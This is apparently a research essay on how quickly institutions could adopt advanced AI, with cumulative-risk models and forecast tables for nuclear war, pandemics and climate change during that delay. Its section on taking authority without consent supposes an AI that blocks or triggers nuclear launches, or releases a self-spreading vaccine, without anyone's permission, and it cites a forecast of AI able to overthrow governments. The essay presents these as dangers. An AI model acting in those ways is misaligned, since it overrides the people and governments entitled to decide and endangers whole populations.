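If the number of robots doubled every year, one million would become about one billion in ten years. That many robots would transform the energy system, because they could replace coal plants, string power lines and make transformers faster than any human workforce. They would help less with vaccine trials, which have to wait for people's immune systems to respond.

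The first two stages are more plausible than the third, since people already build factories and robots but have never built a self-copying, general-purpose machine of that size. But every part of the supply chain has to grow together. A new mine takes about 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, because of exploration and construction as well as permits and local opposition. Robots could speed up the digging, and recycling or a change of materials might reduce the need for new mines. Governments would still control the permits, and they might issue them quickly in a race with a rival or refuse them after a serious accident.

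### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, however much of it there is:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
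- People impose constraints through laws, habits and government decisions.
- Physical laws set limits that no design can exceed.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and expects AI to find ways round many of them over time, for example by designing laboratory experiments that replace tests on people. He concludes that AI could make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100.

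Vaccine and drug trials show how AI could reduce a delay without eliminating it. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. Suppose 20% of patients with a disease die. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 200 patients in each group to show a clear benefit from a drug that halves the death rate, but about 6,000 in each group if the drug cuts it by only a tenth. An AI that found much stronger drugs would therefore shorten the time needed to show a benefit, though regulators would still want a large trial to look for rare side effects.

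Erdil and the economist Matthew Barnett were more sceptical, arguing in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, with research contributing much less. If they are right, a brilliant AI scientist alone will not bring the largest benefits, which will arrive only after millions of organisations are using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence can replace slow real-world trials.

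The human constraints on Amodei's list differ from the others. An AI cannot discover a better law the way it can discover a better drug, because a law has no force until people with the authority to make it adopt it. Amodei adds that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. A trustworthy AI would therefore have to wait for people's permission, at least wherever the law requires it.

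### Integration, replacement and parallel systems

There are three ways for AI to produce a result that a slow institution now provides. The institution can adopt AI (integration), a new organisation can take over its job (replacement), or people can get the result elsewhere while the institution carries on as before (a parallel system). Replacement and parallel systems are both forms of bypass.

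Integration has often failed in government computing. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, a system for managing investigations, in 2005 after spending about $170 million. Its replacement, Sentinel, also ran late until the FBI took over the programming in 2010 with a much smaller team and finished it in 2012. Better programmers evidently made a difference, so AI that writes good code could have helped.

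AI would have done less for England's health service. In 2002 the government began a programme to give hospitals centrally chosen electronic records, and in 2011 it dismantled it after spending billions of pounds. The software was late, but many hospitals also did not want a system somebody else had picked. AI could make it cheap to build a different version for each hospital, which would remove some of that conflict, but the hospitals would still have to agree on how to share records.

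Old organisations can change quickly in wartime when a government insists. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, which freed car makers' factories and workers to build aircraft, tanks and engines. The technology was mostly familiar, and the government supplied the orders, the money and the authority.

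Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, combined new and existing organisations. The government set it up in May 2020 to pay for development and factories, and put an army general in charge of logistics. The new organisation removed much of the financial and logistical delay, while the FDA kept its power to decide whether each vaccine was good enough.

In Nigeria, mobile networks replaced a slow institution, the state telephone company, which had only about half a million working lines in 2001. That year the government sold mobile licences for $285 million each, and by the end of 2005 the mobile networks had more than 15 million subscribers. The mobile operators did not need the state company's wires, but they did need the government's permission to use the airwaves.

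Private rockets followed a similar course. NASA estimated in 2011 that it would have spent nearly $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 by its traditional methods. SpaceX had spent about $300 million. The rocket first flew in 2010, but the US Air Force did not certify it to launch military satellites until 2015. SpaceX had replaced the knowledge, labour and equipment of older launch companies well before it had the authority to launch those satellites.

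All the successful cases had government support in the form of money, orders or a licence. They suggest that an AI company could overtake a slow institution within a few years if a government wanted it to, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so against the government's wishes.

### Nuclear command, vaccine approval and grid connection

AI can most easily replace an institution that supplies mainly knowledge and labour. The table sets out what the three kinds of institution provide.

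| | Nuclear command | Vaccine approval | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judging whether a warning is real | Judging whether a vaccine is safe and works | Predicting which lines a new plant would overload |
| Labour | Watch crews, planners and technicians | Reviewers and factory inspectors | Engineers who check applications and run studies |
| Physical assets | Satellites, radars, bunkers and missiles | Few, since companies run the trials and factories | Lines, transformers and substations |
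| Legal authority | The power to order a launch | Permission to supply the vaccine | The right to connect and to build across land |

Grid connection is the easiest of the three to speed up. AI can already help with the studies, and robots might one day help build the lines. A customer can also avoid the grid by generating its own power, though it may still need permits for the generators. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It ran gas turbines on the site while it waited for more grid power. Campaigners accused it of running dozens of turbines without air permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15.

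The Memphis turbines burn gas, so this kind of bypass doesn't necessarily reduce emissions. Cheaper solar panels and batteries could make it clean, but a dense city would still need transmission lines.

AI could do much of a regulator's reading and analysis for a new vaccine, but the FDA took only 18 days to do this for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. AI might make a larger difference in small countries, where many regulators lack the staff to review a new vaccine and wait for a larger agency to decide first. With good AI, they could make their own decisions and compete with the FDA. Britain's regulator has already acted before the FDA, authorising Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine nine days earlier.

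But approval also gives people a reason to trust a vaccine. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after tests on only 76 people. In a poll early the next year, 62% of Russians did not want it, even though a large trial had by then found that it worked well. A country that let an AI approve vaccines faster could meet the same reluctance, unless the AI already had a good record.

In 2020 a group of scientists called RaDVaC published a recipe for a nasal COVID-19 vaccine and took the vaccine themselves, without going through a regulator. They never ran a trial large enough to show whether it worked. AI could help such a group design a better vaccine and perhaps make it, but the group would still need thousands of volunteers to find out how well the vaccine protected people.

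Nuclear command is much harder to bypass. No company is allowed to set up a rival nuclear force, so a government would have to create any replacement. A parallel system could still supply information. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found more than a hundred Chinese missile silos under construction. A private AI that watched for launches in a similar way might help a president recognise a false alarm, but it might also raise a false alarm itself and cause panic.

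Governments could also make launch authority matter less. They could abolish nuclear weapons by treaty, and AI could help inspectors check that everyone complied. Or they could build a perfect missile shield, though it would stop only missiles, and building it might provoke a rival to attack first. In both cases, AI could supply the technology years before governments agreed on how to use it.

### Taking authority without consent

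Ending the integration delay with an AI that could prevent a nuclear launch without anyone's permission would replace the old danger of nuclear war with a new one. Such an AI could probably also cause a launch, or stop a country from retaliating. Even if its makers intended only to keep the peace, a rival that discovered the system would no longer know who controlled the weapons or whom to call in a crisis, and might attack before the AI could disable the rival's forces.

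The same problem arises in health. Researchers have given wild rabbits an experimental vaccine that spreads from animal to animal. A version for people could protect a population without clinics, deliveries or anyone's agreement. If an AI released one and it caused harm, nobody could withdraw it. Most people would see that as a catastrophe even if the release was meant to help.

The optimistic case for AI getting round slow institutions is weakened because AI that respects human authority has to wait for permission, so the slowest institutions can still hold it up. AI could move much faster if it ignored human authority, but that is what pessimists fear. Christiano forecasts AI able to overthrow the government, which could bypass institutions extremely effectively, and he regards this prospect as a reason for AI companies to pause part of their research.

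People could still choose to give AI more authority. A law might allow it to approve updated flu vaccines, for example, while a human regulator could reverse its decisions. This is less dangerous when the AI's powers are narrow, people can withdraw them and somebody is still able to make the decisions without it. Competition could erode all three conditions. A government that saw a rival hand decisions to AI might do the same before it had finished testing the system, and after ten years few of its officials might remember how to make those decisions themselves.

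### What would favour each side

Over the next few years, the most useful observations on whether advanced AI could get round slow institutions would come from work that depends on several institutions or on physical construction. Evidence from AI laboratories alone will not settle the question.

The case for fast adoption would be stronger if a government replaced a core computer system from the 1960s within two years. A large fall in the total time American power plants wait between applying for a grid connection and starting to run would also strengthen it, because faster studies alone could not achieve that. If the wait for a large transformer also fell from years to months as robots expanded the factories, an industrial explosion would look much more likely. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, which would be an early step in that direction.

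The best sign for vaccines would be a regulator authorising a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus within about 100 days, with enough evidence to make people willing to take it. For nuclear command, outsiders may see very little evidence of progress. Governments could publish the results of trials in which AI worked alongside existing warning crews, but they have strong reasons to keep those results secret.

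Evidence for the slow view would be strongest if AI took over nearly all AI research by 2028 and these waiting times had hardly changed three or four years later. That would show more clearly than any evidence so far that fast AI progress does not necessarily bring fast adoption. If AI progress stalled first, slow adoption would be much weaker evidence, because institutions would have had no AI capable of doing the work.

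## How much risk builds up during the delay?

Recent estimates imply that a 25-year delay would carry a 1 to 6% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people, and a 14 to 53% chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. These ranges cover only the central estimates of different groups, and many individual experts' estimates fall far outside them. Climate change needs a different calculation because its harm accumulates from year to year.

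### From one year to many

The formula for cumulative risk, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes that the years are independent, so that the chance of getting through all *n* of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of starting each year:

- Over 15 years: 1 − 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 7%
- Over 50 years: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The current danger of nuclear war may persist long after transformative AI arrives. If AI arrives in 15 years and armed forces take another 35 to rely on it, that danger could last for 50 years. Some people conclude that nuclear risk matters less if AI is 15 years away than if it is 50 years away, because a war has less time to start first, but this assumes that AI's arrival ends the danger or changes it beyond recognition. Many countries and laws survived the Industrial Revolution, and nuclear arsenals could likewise outlast the arrival of transformative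 AI.

### If protections arrive gradually

In practice, AI would probably reduce the risk bit by bit as institutions adopted it. A simple model is:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀[1 − *rA*(*t*)]

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate in year *t*, *h*₀ is the rate without AI, and *r* is the share of the risk that AI removes once everyone relevant has adopted it. *A*(*t*) is the share that has adopted it so far, which follows an S-curve and reaches half in year *T*:

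*A*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *T*)))

The cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−∫*h* d*t*), where the integral is the area under the hazard curve.

As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose that *h*₀ is 1% a year, *r* is 0.8 and the steepness *k* is 0.3. With this value of *k*, adoption takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

| Year in which adoption reaches half (*T*) | Area under the hazard curve over 50 years | Cumulative risk |
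|---|---|---|
| Full adoption from the start | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.42 | 34% |
| Never | 0.50 | 39% |

Each extra year of delay adds about 0.6 percentage points to the cumulative risk. The AI's effectiveness matters just as much. If it removed only 40% of the risk, the cumulative risk at a *T* of 25 would be 33%, almost the same as waiting until year 40 for the more effective AI.

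AI could also raise the risk before it lowers it, as the rise in AI-assisted hacking suggests. To include this, let *D*(*t*) be a second S-curve for the spread of dangerous uses, and *u* the extra risk they eventually bring:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀[1 + *uD*(*t*)][1 − *rA*(*t*)]

Suppose that dangerous uses of AI add 50% to the risk and spread halfway by year 5, while protections take until year 25 to spread that far. Suppose also that the protections work against both the original risk and the new dangers. The annual risk then climbs to about 1.4% in the second decade before falling to 0.3%. The cumulative risk over 50 years is 34%, the same as if AI had been harmless but its protections had come 15 years later. If the protections work only against the original risk, the cumulative risk is 41%, slightly worse than never having AI at all.

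A rise in annual risk is a poor guide to whether faster progress is harmful overall. If dangerous uses took 15 years to reach half their full spread and protections took 40, the risk in year 10 would fall from 1.4% to 1.1%, but the 50-year total would rise from 34% to 42%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, too, faster progress can raise the hazard at first without raising the total risk.

### When nobody knows the annual risk

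Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one, which averages to 24%. Using the average annual rate, 1.05%, gives 27%. This is too high because a high-risk world will often have had a catastrophe before the 30 years are up, and the remaining years cannot make that more likely. Over a century, the correct figure is 48%, while the average rate gives 65%.

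Each year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the true rate is low. After 30 such years, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to 64%, and the expected annual risk falls from 1.05% to 0.78%, even though the actual danger may not have changed.

### Bad decades and linked disasters

Dangerous years tend to cluster, because a hostile government or a broken treaty can raise the risk for a long time. The cumulative risk depends heavily on when such a period comes. Suppose that one decade in the next 50 years carries a 3% annual risk and the other years 0.5%, and that from year 25 onward AI removes 80% of each year's risk. If the dangerous decade comes first, the cumulative risk is 33%. If it starts in year 25 or later, the cumulative risk is 18%. Someone who expects the next ten years to be unusually tense should therefore expect less benefit from protections that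 arrive in the 2050s.

Different hazards can be linked too. If three hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over 30 years and are independent, there is a 27% chance of at least one catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of all three. If the catastrophes always happened together, both figures would be 10%. The real figures are probably in between. For example, a nuclear war would destroy hospitals and vaccine factories that countries need in a pandemic.

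The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that forecasters who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk. This may come from general optimism or pessimism, so it is weak evidence that the disasters themselves would coincide.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks, debated them in teams and revised their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives their median estimates for three levels of nuclear disaster by the end of 2030.

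| Outcome by 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in one event | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.001% | 0.02% |

The superforecasters judged the mildest of these outcomes to be 4,000 times as likely as the worst. The experts' estimate of 4.5% is weak evidence because only four of them answered that question.

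Some studies use an even lower threshold. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), "use" includes any nuclear detonation outside a country's own territory, even a remote test that hurts nobody. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a war to turn nuclear.

The tournament's three questions do not cover the collapse of civilisation, which most people would place between the last two rows of the table. Collapse is hard to define because governments and trade could fail in some regions and survive in others, or recover after fifty years.

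### Estimates of nuclear risk

Only one war in the 81 years since 1945 has involved nuclear weapons, which suggests an annual risk of about 1.2%. But only one country had them in that war, so nobody could retaliate. If forecasters exclude it, they have no cases, and the 3/*n* rule of thumb for rare side effects in vaccine trials gives an upper limit of about 3.7% for the annual risk. One tournament team noted that different choices of base rate changed the answer by a factor of ten or more.

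Other forecasters start from close calls:

annual risk = close calls per year × chance that a close call leads to war

Ten serious close calls in 80 years would imply an annual risk of war of about 0.6% if each had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to war, or 0.06% if each had a 1 in 200 chance. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, but others think both sides were always going to back down. Some incidents may still be secret. People also disagree about how to interpret false alarms like the one in 1983, when a warning system failed but an officer caught the failure.

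Older surveys put the risk of nuclear use fairly high. Eleven nuclear experts surveyed in 1997 gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or about 0.7% a year. Seventy-nine security experts surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or about 2.2% a year. No attack occurred in that time. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on forecasts made early in that war, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%. The forecasters thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely cause.

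*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest expert survey of nuclear risk. Between March and August 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires.

The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, the expert and superforecaster medians come to 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

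The experts expected the risk to vary from year to year. The median expert gave China a 25% chance of invading Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 about 2.3 times as likely. Someone who held both views and put the overall risk at 5% would put it at 11.5% if China invades and about 2.8% if it does not. Events in the next few years could therefore change the risk substantially, before most nuclear forces are likely to rely on AI. The survey predates the 2026 war on Iran.

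These estimates are noisy. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, by 2050. The 2024 group gave a lower chance, 1%, to a much smaller toll of ten million deaths by 2045. The tournament's later deadline can explain only a little of the difference. The groups also contained different people, and the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

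### Estimates of pandemic risk

Researchers can learn from many more past pandemics than nuclear wars. *Pandemic risk*, an economic study of influenza, defines risk as the annual probability of a pandemic above a given severity. The return time is one divided by that probability, so an annual risk of 1% means a return time of 100 years. At that risk, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 100 years is 63%.

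*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a record of large epidemics over four centuries. It finds that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its severity increases, so very large ones are less rare than people might expect. It puts the chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime at about 38%, and says this could double in the coming decades as people disturb more animal habitats.

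News reports of the study gave conflicting figures. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* put the risk at 2% a year, which gives a 78% chance over a 75-year life, whereas a 38% lifetime chance implies only about 0.6% a year. Michael Penn's account gives a return time of 59 years after allowing for the expected increase in risk. That is 1.7% a year, or about 72% over a lifetime, which is close to double 38%. The higher annual figures therefore seem to describe the risk the researchers expect in the future, and 0.6% the present risk.

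Marani and colleagues estimate that the annual probability of a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu has varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. Over a 30-year delay, the lower rate gives a cumulative risk of 8% and the higher one 41%. The record covers outbreaks that people could not treat, so a modern outbreak of the same virus might kill fewer people, though it could also spread faster.

Simulations can account for modern travel and medicine. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report on reducing early deaths, describes how Nita Madhav and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of respiratory pandemics, from the first human infection to global spread. In 2021 Metabiota, the company where Madhav then worked, put the annual probability of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2.5 to 3.3%, or 47 to 57% over 25 years. That annual probability is about five times the one implied by Marani and colleagues'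 lifetime figure.

Estimates for much worse pandemics rest on little evidence. Marani and colleagues calculated in a conference abstract that pandemics killing most of the world's people would now occur less than 12,000 years apart on average. Penn's account described this as a pandemic that eliminates all human life, a far more extreme event, and noted that the figure is not in the published paper. No epidemic in the record came close to either level, so the calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the median participant gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction.

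### Estimates of existential risk

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compare the superforecasters' estimates with those in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The pandemic figures come from a separate survey conducted after the tournament.

| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | Extinction, by 2100 | Existential catastrophe, by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
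| Natural pandemic | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 17% |

Ord's category, existential catastrophe, includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. This broader definition may explain some of the differences between the estimates, but surely not all. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, while Ord thought an engineered pandemic was 33 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause an existential catastrophe.

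The tournament's experts were more worried than its superforecasters, with medians of 20% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 6% for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. For nuclear weapons, the two groups disagreed much more about extinction than about smaller catastrophes. A likely reason is nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause it, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would.

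In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen since *The Precipice* was published and climate risk had fallen, but that it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had gone up or down. The reasons for the nuclear increase included the war in Ukraine and the last American-Russian arms treaty, which was due to expire in February 2026. The largest private funder of work on nuclear risk, which had supplied about 45% of the money, had also left the field. Ord gave no new estimates because the original ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

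### The risk over delays of different lengths

The next table converts some of these estimates to annual rates and applies them to three possible delays. It assumes that the rates stay constant and that AI has no effect until the delay ends.

| Event | Source | Annual risk | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | Metabiota | About 3% | 26% | 53% | 70% |
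| Pandemic like COVID-19 | Marani and colleagues | 0.6% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.24% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 2022 tournament, experts | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

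The pandemic rows do not include the extra risk that AI-assisted attackers might add.

Forecasts that run to 2045 or 2100 should already reflect the effect people expected AI to have, so subtracting a further AI benefit from them may count it twice. But the tournament's superforecasters showed little sign of expecting AI to make nuclear weapons much safer. Williams and colleagues calculated annual rates from the superforecasters' estimates of the risk that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity. The rates are 0.056% up to 2030, 0.063% up to 2050 and 0.051% up to 2100. The superforecasters made these estimates just before ChatGPT appeared, and some teams listed AI's effect on nuclear risk as an open question.

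### Why climate change is not a yearly lottery

A year without a nuclear war leaves the danger roughly as it was, but a year of emissions makes the following years warmer. The harm depends on the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, and people suffer some of it every year:

total harm = ∫ *D*(*W*(*t*)) d*t*

A ten-year delay could add up to about 0.2°C of warming. If yearly damage grows with the square of warming, going from 1.8 to 2.0°C adds 0.76 units of damage a year, while going from 2.8 to 3.0°C adds 1.16, about 50% more. The added damage recurs every year until the temperature comes down.

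The chance of crossing a climate tipping point depends mainly on how hot the world gets. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5°C, each extra 0.2°C of warming within that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of crossing it, and another decade at the same temperature adds nothing. Extreme weather is closer to a risk that recurs every year, since any bad year could ruin harvests on several continents, but the odds change as the world warms.

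An estimate like Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change mostly reflects uncertainty about facts that do not change from year to year. Ord breaks the question into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause and how much damage the warming will do. When Ord wrote the book, scientists thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming. By 2021 they had narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C. That lowered Ord's estimate of the risk, although the climate was no safer. Emissions had also turned out lower than in the worst scenarios, which did reduce the danger.

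### Can anyone estimate such small probabilities?

Many people object that these numbers are guesses. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened, but there have been too few nuclear wars to show how often forecasts of them are right. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The Carnegie Endowment reports that their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

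Estimates of the risk differ partly because small disagreements multiply. At three workshops in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 experts how likely a crisis was to pass through a series of steps, from the first deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. If there are five steps, one expert could reasonably give each a 30% chance, which makes the total 0.24%. Another could reasonably give each 60%, which makes the total 7.8%, or 32 times as high.

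The Carnegie Endowment still found the exercise useful because it showed which steps the experts disagreed about. For example, they were divided over whether a country would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after heavy fighting began. This question is narrower than whether there will be a nuclear war, and historians and military planners can find evidence on it.

Leaders also rely on such probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew that November, so nobody will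 know whether the estimate was right, but it influenced American policy.

The wording of a question can affect estimates of risk more than the evidence does. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. The choice of experts may also affect the estimates. About 42% of the experts in the tournament and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction.

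Accuracy on short-term questions does not establish who is right about the long term. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, and the most accurate were about as worried about long-term risks as the others. Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated technological progress. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

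The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to use medians. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked predictions made up to 25 years earlier. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Their advantage may not extend to predicting war, because nuclear weapons spread slowly and leave a long trail of evidence, while a war could start within an hour.

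Comparisons between delays are more reliable than the probabilities themselves. As long as the cumulative risk is small, it is close to *n* × *p*, so halving the delay roughly halves the risk whether *p* is 0.01% or 0.5%. But the number of lives this would save still depends on *p*, as does the choice between spending money on reducing the risk of nuclear war or of pandemics.

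## Which prevention work is still worth doing?

Crisis hotlines, sewage monitoring and heat warnings can start reducing harm within about three years, so they are worth having even if institutions adopt AI quickly. An arms treaty or a new type of vaccine takes closer to ten years, so its value depends much more on how long adoption takes. Still, giving up on slow projects that promise much larger benefits would make sense only if we were very confident that adoption would be quick. This comparison does not address whether any of this work is a better use of money than making AI safe.

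### Three arguments for stopping

Many of the obstacles to prevention are political or physical, so optimists need to explain how AI will soon do this work better than people can. Campaigners would still have to change any laws that stood in a law-abiding AI's way. The optimists' argument is stronger for research, because AI could make many of today's studies obsolete. Even then, people who stop an outbreak three years before AI could have done so will have saved lives. Some critics reply that such an AI would solve AI safety too, making that work equally pointless, but this reply is weak because the optimists' argument assumes that somebody has already made AI safe.

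The risk of an AI catastrophe is a weak reason to abandon other projects if it is about 1 in 10, as Ord estimates, because they would keep about 90% of their value. Pessimists think AI will probably kill everyone, and argue that nothing else matters unless people prevent that. A global nuclear war would also ruin most other projects, yet hardly anyone thinks that all charities should work on preventing one. The pessimists' argument is stronger if the chance of catastrophe is nine in ten, since other projects would then keep only about 10% of their value. But some AI disasters would leave survivors, who would badly need food reserves and working hospitals.

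Other people expect AI to change the world so unpredictably that today's plans will be useless, so they recommend saving money until the situation is clearer. This makes sense only if better information will arrive in time to act on it. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't clear up until the change is under way, when only blunt responses will be left. Unpredictability also doesn't change a project's expected value if AI is as likely to help the project as to hinder it, and by as much.

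A foundation can save its money for ten years, but a government can't do the same with the skills of its arms negotiators. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the loss of trained staff, routines, professional relationships and the capacity to prepare for talks. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes cuts affecting two international bodies that check compliance with weapons bans. Yet in December 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that China, Russia and the United States were to discuss reducing nuclear risk. A government that has let its experts go will have less to offer at such talks.

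### What could AI solve by itself?

Four questions help to identify the projects that AI is most likely to make unnecessary:

1. How many things have to go right? A project may need new knowledge, a change in public attitudes, political support and money.
2. Can AI help with each of them?
3. Will AI also help the project's opponents?
4. When does the benefit arrive?

Suppose AI has a 70% chance of overcoming any one obstacle. It would then have a 70% chance of solving a problem whose only obstacle is scientific, but a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of solving one with four independent obstacles. Real obstacles are often linked. For example, a cheap vaccine wins political support more easily than an expensive one. The true chance of overcoming all four would therefore usually be between 24% and 70%.

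Vaccine platforms, which reuse one basic design against many diseases, are among the easier projects for AI to take over. Much of the difficulty is scientific, and few people want the vaccines to fail, though somebody still has to pay for the trials. AI can also analyse sewage samples, but a city has to keep collecting them.

It is hard to judge whether arms treaties are still worth pursuing, because AI could help inspectors look for hidden warheads and also help a cheating government hide them. Emissions cuts face a similar problem, because AI that lowers the cost of solar panels can also help oil companies find more oil.

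A crisis hotline between governments needs almost no new technology, so better AI adds little. The difficulty is getting leaders to use the hotline. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

### Years to benefit

Washington and Moscow had a working hotline by August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Arms reduction treaties take longer. Talks on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, began in 2009, and the two countries had until 2018 to meet its limits. The same process took about 19 years for its predecessor, START I.

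Adapting to climate change can take a few years or several decades. In 2010 a heatwave killed about 1,300 people in the Indian city of Ahmedabad, and by 2013 the city had a plan to warn residents and prepare hospitals. Jeremy Hess and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the plan was preventing more than 1,000 deaths a year, though with wide uncertainty. London's Thames Barrier took eight years to build, after two decades of planning and argument.

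The benefit of emissions cuts also takes time to appear. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2014 that carbon dioxide causes its greatest warming about ten years after people emit it.

The table uses rough times based on these cases and those in earlier sections. It counts the integration delay from today, as if AI could already do each job. If capable AI is five years away, each project gains up to five more years.

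| Project | Years to benefit | Years of benefit with a 5-year delay | With a 15-year delay | With a 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 1 | 4 | 14 | 39 |
| National sewage monitoring | 2 | 3 | 13 | 38 |
| City heat-warning plan | 3 | 2 | 12 | 37 |
| Vaccine platform | 8 | 0 | 7 | 32 |
| Transmission line | 8 | 0 | 7 | 32 |
| Arms reduction treaty | 9 | 0 | 6 | 31 |
| Flood barrier | 10 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
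| Emissions cut (full effect on warming) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 30 |

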